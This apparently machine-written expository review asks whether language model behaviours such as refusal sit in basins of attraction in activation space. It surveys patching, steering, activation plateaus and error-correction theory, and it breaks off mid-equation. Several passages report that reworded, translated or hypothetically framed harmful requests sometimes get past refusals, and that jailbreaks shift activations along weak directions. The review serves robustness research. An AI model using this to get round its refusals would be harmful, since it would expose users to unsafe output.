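# Basins of attraction in activation space as an explanation of why language models keep their behaviour when prompts change

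## What it would mean for a behaviour to sit in a basin

In a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes over time, a basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the system ends up in the same place. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor and the inside of the bowl is its basin. Researchers have used this idea to explain the behaviour of large language models. On this account, a behaviour such as refusing a harmful request corresponds to a region among the model's internal states. States that start near the region end up in it, or at least lead to the same output, so most changes to a prompt do not change the answer.

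An explanation has to account for behaviour that usually stays steady when prompts change but occasionally fails suddenly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five wordings of each of 370 harmful requests on five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The wordings were the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical framing. The refusal rate, averaged over the models, stayed between 75 and 82 per cent for every wording. But depending on the model, 5 to 13 per cent of the requests drew a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the others. Random variation does not account for this, because when the team sent the original wording to two of the models five times, no request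 went from safe to unsafe. No single rewording produced unsafe answers everywhere.

Rewording can also turn an acceptance into a refusal. Zhou and colleagues ran 250 harmless prompts through the same procedure, and models refused 6 to 18 per cent of them only after rewording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 prompts to test for this problem and found models that accept one phrasing of a request and refuse a close paraphrase. So an explanation has to cover both the many rewordings that leave the answer unchanged and the few that reverse it.

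### Activations, and how researchers disturb them

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that many of these studies use, the list has 4,096 entries. The vector travels through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer computes something from the vector, and from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds the result. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write this as

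xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + cᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector that enters layer i and cᵢ is that layer's contribution. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Each activation is thus a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the activation space. From the last token's final vector the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. One trip through the stack is a forward pass.

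Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a disturbance stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its opposite. A disturbance that stays may still be harmless, if no later layer reads it. Much of the dispute about basins is over whether later layers cancel disturbances or simply don't read them.

Changing the prompt is the simplest way to disturb a model, but it doesn't let the experimenter control how far the activations move. Two other methods change the activations directly. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a version in which the experimenter runs the model on a corrupted text, inserts the activations from a clean text at one layer, and checks whether the clean answer returns. Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen strength. Researchers commonly make this vector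 by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. If the sets are harmful and harmless requests, the difference is the refusal direction. If adding the vector changes the behaviour, that is evidence of causation, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that it may not reveal the whole mechanism.

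### A process with two basins

In the smallest useful example, we start with a single number x, double it, apply the function tanh (which maps any number to one between −1 and 1), and repeat. Each step is x → tanh(2x).

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.1 | Start at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.64 | −0.64 |
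| 4 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| End | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

There are two attractors, at about 0.96 and −0.96. Every positive starting value leads to the upper one and every negative value to the lower one, so the basins are the positive and negative numbers, with zero as the boundary. Moving the start from 0.3 to 0.1 doesn't change which attractor it reaches, but moving it the same distance again, to −0.1, does. The refusals follow the same pattern, in that the outcome depends on whether a change crosses the boundary, which the size of the change alone does not determine.

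Contraction, the shrinking of the distance between two nearby states, is a separate property. One step multiplies a tiny gap by the slope of the function, 2(1 − tanh²(2x)). Close to the attractor the slope is about 0.17, so each step shrinks a gap to about a sixth of its size. At zero the slope is 2, so a gap doubles. Gaps grow within about 0.44 of zero and shrink beyond that. States that start at 0.3 and 0.1 are in the same basin, but they move apart at first. The gap between them grows from 0.20 to 0.34 to 0.42, then shrinks to 0.28, 0.10 and 0.02. Someone who stopped the process after two steps would conclude that it drives states apart.

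Neuroscientists have worked with attractors for decades, and their criteria are stricter than everyday use of the term. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. In a real system, they look for states that gather in a small part of the space, return there after a disturbance, and persist for a long time without outside input. An attractor can be a single point, a loop, or a chaotic set in which neighbouring states drift apart but stay within the set.

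### Layers, tokens and turns

Three different processes in a language model have attracted this vocabulary.

The first is the passage of an activation through successive layers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calls depth "a form of discrete time", and the formula for the residual stream does look like a process that takes one step per layer. But here "attractor" is only an analogy. In the tanh example the same function acts at every step, while each layer of a network has its own weights, so one layer may leave a point in place and the next may move it. The definition also depends on where states *eventually* flow, but a network with 32 layers stops after 32 steps. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved activations to new positions and watched where they went. They acknowledge that transformers (the type of network behind nearly all language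 models) lack inherent dynamics in time, and they use the term "pseudo-attractor".

Growth and shrinkage over a limited number of layers remain perfectly measurable. If a small disturbance has size |δ₀| at the input and |δ_L| after L layers, the growth rate is

λ = (1/L) · log(|δ_L| / |δ₀|)

which is positive when disturbances grow and negative when they shrink. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, computed this rate in small networks that they had trained to sort points in a plane into two classes. In narrow networks with many layers, ridges of high growth ran along the boundary between the classes, and the authors describe the areas on either side as basins of attraction. In wide networks the ridges faded away, although those networks also sorted at least 98 per cent of the points correctly. A network can evidently give reliable,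 distinct answers without any visible wall between them. Whether this carries over to language models, which are much wider and have a different design, is unclear.

Generating text token by token is closer to a true dynamical system, since the model applies the same weights at every step. Its state is all the text so far, which keeps growing and so never returns to an earlier value. An attractor must therefore be a lasting feature of the text, such as its being a refusal. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signatures of chaos in models that write out their reasoning, meaning that small differences grow as the text goes on. This is compatible with a basin, because two refusals can diverge word by word and both remain refusals, much as states on a chaotic attractor move apart without leaving it.

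In a conversation, each turn is a step, and the user adds new text every time, so the system does not run on its own. Experimenters can avoid this by feeding a model its own output. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, did so for 30 steps with GPT-4o-mini, inserting a passage of foreign text partway and grouping the texts into clusters by similarity. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time, simply because sampling is random. To show that a disturbance pushed a conversation out of its basin, an experiment must therefore find that disturbed and undisturbed runs end in different clusters more often than that.

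We can infer little about one process from findings about the others. Later layers might remove most of a disturbance but leave enough to change the first word of an answer, which then stays in the text and influences everything after it. A conversation could also be very stable even if disturbances don't shrink between layers.

### Four claims of rising strength

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes the strong claim that the layers "funnel activations toward a set of attracting basins". Other papers use the same words for much weaker claims, so it helps to separate four claims.

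1. Clustering: prompts with similar meaning, or prompts that get the same treatment, produce activations that lie close together at some layer.
2. Flat outputs: within some region of activation space, moving the activation hardly changes what the model puts out. Such regions are called stable regions or activation plateaus.
3. Contraction: the network shrinks disturbances, so that a displaced activation moves closer to where it would have been.
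4. Return: after a push large enough to displace the behaviour itself, the behaviour comes back once the push has stopped.

Clustering is the easiest sign of a basin to find and the easiest to over-interpret. Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 28 prompts about four fictional worlds, including Narnia and Star Wars. At layer 24 the activations fell into four groups, one per world, though the prompts shared almost no keywords. They suggest that, for each concept, the layers act like a single contraction (a map that shrinks distances) applied repeatedly. They fit such a map to the data, and it reproduces the positions of the activations fairly well, but they allowed only contractions in the fit, so it assumes the shrinking rather than testing for it. They directly observed that different prompts on one topic end up together, but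 did not test whether an activation pushed out of its group comes back.

Flat outputs can occur with no contraction at all. Suppose a model computes a single score s from an activation and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the S-shaped curve that statisticians call a sigmoid. Raising s from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from 5 to 6 lifts it from 0.993 to 0.998, which an experimenter would record as no change. Yet the score moved by one full unit both times, and nothing absorbed the disturbance. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove a version of this for a classifier that separates two bell-shaped clouds of points with equal spread. With the usual training objective, the ideal score responds equally strongly to small changes of the input everywhere. The probability responds with strength

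(α/4) · sech²(αr/2)

where r is the distance from the boundary and α grows with the separation of the clouds. The function sech² is 1 at zero and falls towards zero on both sides, so the probability is sensitive at the boundary and flat far from it. Here the plateau is a product of the last conversion, from score to probability.

Establishing contraction requires tracking the disturbance itself. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injects a vector into the residual stream and compares the disturbed activation with the undisturbed one. Over the following layers, the component of their difference along the injected vector decays exponentially, and the angle between the two activations shrinks. The decay is stronger evidence than the shrinking angle, because activations generally increase in norm from layer to layer, so the angle between them can shrink even when the difference keeps its full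 size. But the decay doesn't show whether the difference has vanished or has turned into other directions.

None of this yet shows that a behaviour returns after being displaced, because a disturbance that fades before it affects the answer has not displaced the behaviour. To test for return, an experimenter has to change the answer, remove the disturbance, and see whether the original answer comes back. A steering vector applied at every token cannot test this, since the changed behaviour may last only while the vector is applied.

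### Explanations that need no basin

One alternative is a threshold on a linear direction. For example, the model might refuse whenever an activation points far enough along the refusal direction. Rewording a prompt would then rarely change the behaviour if the activation was far above the threshold, but could easily change it if the activation was close. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a probabilistic form using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model shows a behaviour and the probability that it does not. Examples in the prompt add to the log-odds, and steering shifts them in proportion to its strength. A sigmoid converts the log-odds into a probability, so steady additions produce sudden changes in behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks that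 mostly asked the model to answer as a certain personality would, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with probabilities that were not used to fit it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result in a simplified language model, where steering at strength α multiplies the probability of each token z by exp(αM(z)), up to rescaling, with M(z) a fixed number for that token.

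A sharp flip in probability is not evidence for a basin, because the threshold account predicts one too. On that account, log-odds change linearly as the push grows, and pushes at right angles to the direction have little effect. If the network corrects disturbances, log-odds should barely change under small pushes, then change sharply once the push is large enough. Plotting log-odds instead of probabilities is a simple way to check which pattern holds.

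A second possibility is that early layers discard wording. If the first layers extract the meaning of a prompt, later layers receive almost the same activation for two paraphrases. The clusters that Chytas and Singh found fit this explanation as well as theirs. Failures would occur when the early layers extract the wrong meaning, for example from a sentence that switches language halfway. This is also contraction, but only in the early layers and only of the differences that paraphrasing produces. Injecting an artificial disturbance into the middle of the network would test this explanation. If the early layers alone account for the stability, later layers should not shrink the disturbance.

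Networks also contain redundant components. Several may write the same signal into the residual stream, so disturbing one leaves enough of the signal intact. Patrawala and colleagues describe related work on self-repair, in which later components compensate when an experimenter removes earlier ones. They studied ordinary runs, with nothing removed, and found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families. The layers' contributions have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 unrelated ones. The correction grows roughly in proportion to what the previous layer wrote. A rule like that could shrink a disturbance without favouring any particular end state. A process that shrinks the distance between any two states by the same proportion has one basin, the whole space, so it cannot explain why there are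 two behaviours with a boundary between them. If redundancy is the explanation, a model should withstand damage to single components and weaken as more are damaged. Redundancy gives no reason to expect the same resistance when someone shifts the summed residual stream, which all later components read.

The last rival explanation, self-conditioning, concerns whole responses. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", a refusal is by far the most likely continuation, because text that begins this way nearly always continues as a refusal. The behaviour then persists because those words are already in the context, and nothing in the layers has to pull activations back. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards refusal at only the first token of its answer to a harmless question. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens lay in the refusal region with no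 further steering. This result is consistent with a basin, but self-conditioning also predicts it. Later tokens can also attend to the stored activations of the steered token, as well as to the text. Giving an unsteered model the same opening words would separate the effect of the text from the effect of those activations.

In a sense, self-conditioning is one way for a token-by-token process to have a basin, if we treat the text as its state. This explanation competes with the claim that the geometry of activations holds the behaviour in place, and it predicts that persistence depends on which text remains in the model's context. Kaplanski's loops support this prediction. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved about 36 per cent of runs out of their original cluster for the rest of the run. When the loop kept the full history, the same insertion moved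 about half of runs, and inserting 1,500 tokens moved 75 to 80 per cent. The model and its weights were the same in both cases.

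## Activation patching: how outputs respond when activations are interpolated or nudged

The idea that the geometry of activations keeps a model's behaviour stable is easiest to study within a single forward pass, before the model has written any text that could influence it. The experimenter moves one activation through the space in small steps and measures the output at each step. If the space contains regions where different activations have nearly the same effect, the output should stay nearly constant within a region and change quickly at its boundary.

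### The interpolation experiment

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment on pairs of prompts in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's top prediction was "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second.

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the last token's activation after the first layer. Call these A and B.
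2. Run the first prompt again, but replace that activation with A + α(B − A), where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 0.5 the activation is halfway to B.
3. Take the last token's activation after the final layer and measure its distance from the one in the undisturbed run.
4. Repeat for 50 evenly spaced values of α.

In symbols, the measured distance is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

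where F stands for all the layers after the first, running on the first prompt, and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. Dividing by d(1) gives a curve that runs from 0 to 1. If the output responded in proportion to the change, the curve would be a straight diagonal.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the curves for three such pairs were flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. The difference between the model's scores for its two top predictions, such as "quiet" and "a", jumped in a similar way, so the distance reflects a real change in what the model predicts.

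By contrast, the curve was close to straight between two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues infer that such prompts share a stable region. This is plausible, but because every curve ends at 1 after the division, a straight line shows only that the output moved steadily from one prompt's value to the other's, not how far it moved. If the region strongly attracted everything inside it to one point, the two prompts would have had almost the same output.

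In *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) reported flat areas, where changing an activation barely affects the output, in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Their main test rotated an activation in a random direction, keeping its length constant, instead of moving it towards the activation from a second prompt. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Around an activation from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Around a random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations, it rose immediately.

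So the flatness is specific to the regions where real activations lie. Heimersheim warns that there may be "trivial explanations" for this, and that the comparison may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike any it normally produces.

### Size and training sharpen the boundaries

Janiak and colleagues tested whether the pattern held beyond a few chosen sentences, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. They ran the test on five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, three from the Qwen2 family and two from the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo family. The median curve had the same flat ends and jump, and in both families the jump was steeper in larger models.

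These pairs are less natural than the hand-picked ones. When two prompts share everything except the last token, the end of the interpolation reproduces exactly what the model would do on the second prompt. When the prompts are unrelated, the endpoint places the second prompt's activation after the first prompt's words, a combination that no text would produce, so the curves for unrelated pairs compare a real state with an artificial one.

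Janiak and colleagues tracked how the regions form by using published OLMo checkpoints from different stages of training. Before training, when the weights were random, the curves were nearly straight. They grew steeper during training, and stopped steepening sooner in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. An untrained network has the same layers and nonlinear functions as a trained one, so the architecture alone does not produce plateaus.

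A steeper median curve could mean that existing boundaries had narrowed or that the model had formed more regions, so that more pairs had a boundary between them. To investigate, the team took flat slices through activation space, each passing through three real activations, and coloured every point by which of the three activations produced the most similar output. Early in training, the colours blended smoothly. Later, patches of solid colour appeared and their borders kept narrowing. In some slices a patch also seemed to split in two, so both changes may be happening.

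The regions are also large. An interpolation between the activations of two dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B seemed to cross a single boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. A region is therefore much larger than the area in which every gate keeps the same sign, and its boundary isn't simply the point where one gate changes sign.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but they name Google's Gemma as a notable exception. However, the most detailed later study of plateaus mainly used a Gemma model and found plateaus in it.

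### Plateaus form mostly in the MLPs

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately through nonlinear units. Either could produce a plateau. Attention, for instance, assigns each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, and a weight already close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to a small change in the activations.

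In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, the plateaus build up gradually. The curve's ends get flatter and its jump gets steeper when measured after each successive layer, so no single layer is responsible. The curve's sharpness depends mostly on how many layers lie between the patch and the measurement, although early layers sharpen it more than the same number of late ones. The Qwen2 results are consistent with this. When Janiak and colleagues patched Qwen2-1.5B after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

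Freezing parts of the network separates the contributions of attention and the MLPs. To freeze the MLPs, the experimenter replaces each MLP's output at every step of the walk with its average over all the steps. In GPT-2 Large, this removes the plateaus completely. Freezing attention in the same way changes the curves very little. Finlayson and colleagues likewise attribute the effect mainly to the feedforward layers. The MLPs' outputs also respond weakly to small changes on the plateaus and strongly at the boundary, which is consistent with this explanation.

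The small effect of attention is also evidence against the plateaus arising mainly because attention recovers information about the original prompt from earlier tokens. The patch changes only the last token, so that information is still available. But if attention were the main cause, freezing it should have removed the plateaus.

Another possible cause of the plateaus was LayerNorm, which rescales each vector before it enters attention or the MLP. A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm gives almost the same curves, so the plateaus don't require it. LayerNorm may still have shaped them, because the model learned its representations with LayerNorm in place.

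These results don't show what the MLPs are doing. MLPs supply much of the network's nonlinearity, so it isn't very surprising that the curves straighten when MLP outputs stop varying. An MLP would produce a plateau if it corrected slightly wrong activations, but also if it switched between interpretations of the prompt at a threshold without correcting anything.

### Why a network might need error correction

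Theory gives a reason to expect stable regions to remove noise from activations. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), a workshop abstract on the same experiments, describes the regions as "potentially contributing to error correction", an idea that comes from a hypothesis about how networks store information.

Interpretability researchers commonly assume that a network represents each property of the input, called a feature, by its own direction in activation space. On this view, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Using such directions to store more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works as long as only a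 few features are present at a time.

The price is interference. To check whether a feature is present, the network measures how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. Because the directions overlap slightly, every other active feature adds a little to the reading. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, show that if k features are active and their directions are random, this noise has a typical size of

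√(k/d)

in a space of d dimensions, on a scale where an active feature reads about 1 and an inactive one about 0. Suppose that 100 of 20,000 features are active, roughly the numbers that Heimersheim and Mendel use for illustration. In 4,096 dimensions the noise is then about 0.16. If the network counted every reading above 0.5 as a feature, about 14 of the inactive features would appear to be present by chance.

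When a network computes with noisy readings of features, each layer passes its errors to the next. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute logical operations on features, such as "both of these are present". In a simple construction with one layer per step, the error can grow exponentially with depth. To prevent this, they insert a correcting layer after each computing layer. They prove that if the interference starts small enough, one MLP layer can return the same set of features with the interference divided by a large factor. By alternating the two kinds of layer, a network with d dimensions can carry out very deep computations on roughly d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors (d^1.5 is about 260,000 when d is 4,096).

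The function 3x² − 2x³ illustrates the correction. Applied twice, it takes a reading of 0.1 to 0.028 and then 0.002, and a reading of 0.9 to 0.972 and then 0.998. It pushes readings below 0.5 towards 0 and readings above 0.5 towards 1, so "absent" and "present" are attractors with a boundary at 0.5. If language models correct errors this way, each feature has two small basins of its own. That is still contraction, but it is quite different from one broad basin for refusal.

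The theory also explains why plateaus should surround real activations. A nudge in a random direction changes thousands of features by a small amount each, and the correction removes these changes. A nudge of the same size along one feature's direction is concentrated in that feature, so it should cross the threshold sooner.

Real networks may not work this way. The proofs concern features that are either on or off, with few on at once. They show that a network could compute like this, not that trained language models do. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 "weak evidence" for error correction and acknowledge that their whole view of the computation could be "thoroughly confused".

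### Testing the theory with mixtures of directions

A plateau alone can't confirm the theory, since many mechanisms could produce one. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested a more specific prediction. If the network corrects errors feature by feature, it should react more strongly to a push along one feature than to an equally large push split between two.

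They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, on 30 snippets of web text, each five tokens long. At layer 2 they rotated the last token's activation a by an angle θ:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

where u is a direction at right angles to a, with length 1. Rotation keeps the length of the activation constant. A straight walk does not, since halfway between two equally long vectors at right angles the length drops to 71 per cent, and the output could respond to the shorter length instead of the new direction. They measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved and took the median over the 30 snippets.

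The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance reaches a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the largest response that the weaker direction could produce alone. They then pushed activations along many mixtures of the pair, from purely one direction to the other, and found the breaking angle for each mixture.

Let x and y be the two components of the push that just breaks the plateau, each divided by the size of push that breaks it along that direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the points to a superellipse,

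xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

whose shape depends on the exponent p. At p = 2 it is a circle. Only the overall size of the push matters, once each direction's own sensitivity has been taken into account. As p grows, the curve bulges towards a square. In the extreme case each direction has a separate threshold, and a mixture breaks the plateau only when one of its components does so alone. It follows from the formula that an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure push. The factor is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity.

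At p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic function of the push, which can have at most as many independent sensitive directions as the space has dimensions. It therefore cannot favour tens of thousands of features over their mixtures, so error correction for superposition requires p to be above 2.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared three kinds of direction that might be features with three kinds that should not be:

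- Contrastive directions are ordinary steering vectors from matched sets of prompts, such as sentences about "he" and about "she". There were 33, covering concepts, natural languages and programming languages.
- Sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions come from a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.
- MELBO directions come from a search for the pushes that change later activations the most.
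- The controls were random directions, averaged differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push needed for an even mixture, at the mean p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6% |
| SAE | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3% |
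| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | under 1% |

The most informative control is the set of random differences, because the team built them exactly like the contrastive directions, except that the paired texts had no concept in common. Their exponent p was close to 2, so the higher exponent of the contrastive directions probably reflects the concepts and not the averaging. When the team turned contrastive directions step by step towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

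The result for contrastive directions held in five more models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held with other layers, texts, thresholds and measures of the response. Across all these variations the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

The effect is consistent but small. The extra push is 6 per cent, far less than the 41 per cent that separate thresholds would require. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true figure may be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. To check, they ran the same test on a two-layer toy network that removes noise from its input and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons. They knew this network's features exactly, and p was between 3 and 3.4. With less accurate directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones), p dropped to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to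 the values in language models. This shows that their explanation could be right, but the toy network differs so much from a language model that they put little weight on its exact values.

They also offer other readings. Plateaus might reflect a learned robustness "perhaps related to broad basins of attraction" and be unrelated to correcting features. Or real activations might lie near a curved surface of lower dimension, with later layers moving stray points back onto it. The exponent p can't decide between these readings because it compares only the sizes of push that break a plateau, not the effects of smaller pushes. A high p isn't a reliable sign of a feature either, since preliminary searches for the directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Under every reading, the network still responds to some meaningful directions more than to mixtures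 of them.

The plateaus in Gemma-2-9B seem to conflict with the exception that Janiak and colleagues reported for Gemma. The disagreement may arise because one team rotated activations and the other moved them in a straight line.

### Two corrections from GPT-2

Before the work on exponents, Heimersheim and Mendel tested the same prediction more simply. In GPT-2 small, they found that pushing one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than pushing it towards a random point. Since the difference between two real activations should consist of relatively few features, the result looked like support for error correction.

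Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that test. Moving from an activation A towards a target T means adding T − A, which gradually removes A while bringing in T. Removing A could change the output whatever the target is. They therefore built directions from the difference between two other activations, T₁ − T₂, which do not subtract A. On about two million tokens, these directions affected the output less than the ones that subtracted A, and it hardly mattered any more whether T₁ and T₂ were real or random. Heimersheim then added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in the result.

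The correction doesn't undo the finding that plateaus surround real activations, because that comparison varied the starting point and used random directions throughout. The correction also doesn't easily explain the exponents, because although a rotation also shrinks the original activation, it does so by the same factor, cos θ, whichever direction it turns toward.

A second study challenges the theory itself. If the network corrects each feature separately, any activation made of a few features should sit on a plateau, whichever features they are. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*) built such activations from the directions of a sparse autoencoder. In one version they replaced each feature of a real activation with another that occurs about as often, and in a more careful version they also matched the angles between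 the features. They then pushed 1,000 activations of each kind towards random points and recorded when the last layer's activation had moved by a fixed distance.

Nudging real activations changed the output least. Nudging the carefully built synthetic activations changed it no less than nudging random points, and nudging the simpler synthetic ones changed it more. The autoencoder loses some detail when it reconstructs a real activation, but the team found that this loss contributed little to the result. Finlayson and colleagues found a related contrast by probing spheres in activation space, where barriers separate natural activations from one another but not synthetic ones.

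The theory could still be right if the autoencoder's directions are not the features that the network corrects. But the result fits at least as well with a network that is stable around combinations of features that occur together in real text. On that view, stability depends on whether the whole activation resembles those produced by real text, which is closer to a basin or a curved surface than to a separate correction for every feature.

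### Why a saturating output cannot explain everything

A plateau might also come from the conversion of scores into probabilities, as in the earlier sigmoid example. Giglemiani and colleagues found such a plateau when they pushed activations at the very end of GPT-2 small, just before the step that turns the last vector into scores for the possible next tokens. No layers remained to correct the change, but the KL divergence still stayed flat at first and then rose steeply.

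This weakens the GPT-2 evidence that relies on KL divergence, including the 40 degrees of rotation, but plateaus also appear in measurements taken before the model converts its activations into scores and probabilities. Heimersheim and Mendel found them in distances between late activations, Janiak and colleagues measured d(α) before the conversion, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured at the second-to-last layer. The conversion can't have flattened the curve in these experiments.

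A version of the objection still applies, though, because saturation can also happen inside the network. MLP units output almost nothing below their thresholds. If some of them distinguish between two interpretations of a prompt, their contribution to the residual stream will hardly change until the input crosses the boundary between the two. The curve would again be flat and then jump, even though no layer had removed the disturbance.

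The structure of the residual stream offers a way to tell these cases apart. Since each layer only adds to the running vector, the difference between the disturbed run and the original one at the end is

α(B − A) + (changes in what the later layers add)

If the later layers added exactly the same as they did without the disturbance, d(α) would equal α‖B − A‖. A smaller d(α) would show that the layers had cancelled part of the disturbance. A curve divided by d(1) cannot show this. Suppose that A and B are 40 units apart, about the average that Giglemiani and colleagues measured between activations early in GPT-2 small, and that the two outputs end up 400 units apart. At α = 0.1, the disturbance has a length of 4. If the later layers do not react to it, its length will still be 4 at the end. The divided curve shows this as 4/400, or 1 per cent, which looks flat even though the layers cancelled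 none of the disturbance.

Giglemiani and colleagues plotted distances without dividing them, and the part before the jump rose in a straight line instead of staying flat. The slope varied from case to case. The gradual sharpening over the layers of GPT-2 Large is ambiguous for the same reason as the divided curves. The relative distance between two nearby points falls if the layers pull them together, or if the layers push A and B apart while the nearby points keep their distance.

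These experiments establish one of the four claims about basins, that outputs are flat within a region, in the sense that a step within a region changes the output much less than the same step across a boundary. The pairs of similar prompts also give some support to the claim about clustering. Contraction could explain the plateaus, and the theory of error correction gives a reason to expect it, but relative curves and plateau-breaking angles do not measure it.

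These experiments do not test whether a displaced behaviour returns, because they change one token's activation once and examine a single forward pass, which leaves no later point at which the behaviour could come back. They are also only weakly connected to safety. Most of the prompts had only five or ten tokens, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters. Refusal was only one of the 33 contrastive directions, and the experiments measured how far activations moved, not whether the model refused. A jailbreak changes the activations of many tokens at once, in directions that an attacker may have chosen because the model is least robust to them. Even a wide plateau around the last token of a short sentence is little evidence of how many such changes a refusal would survive.

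## Layer measurements: whether later layers undo a disturbance

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that repairs damaged patterns. Its units are either on or off, and the strengths of its connections store a set of patterns. If someone flips a few units of a stored pattern, the network updates one unit at a time, never raising a quantity called the energy. It stops when it can't lower the energy any further, usually back at the original pattern. This makes each stored pattern an attractor in the full sense. Finlayson and colleagues cite Hopfield for their claim that the layers of a language model funnel activations into basins.

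Attention provides a closer link. It compares a vector for the current token, the query, with one vector for each token in the context, the keys. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) extends Hopfield's network to continuous vectors and shows that the new update rule is the attention mechanism of a transformer. If the columns of a matrix X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, the rule is

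ξ_new = X · softmax(βXᵀξ)

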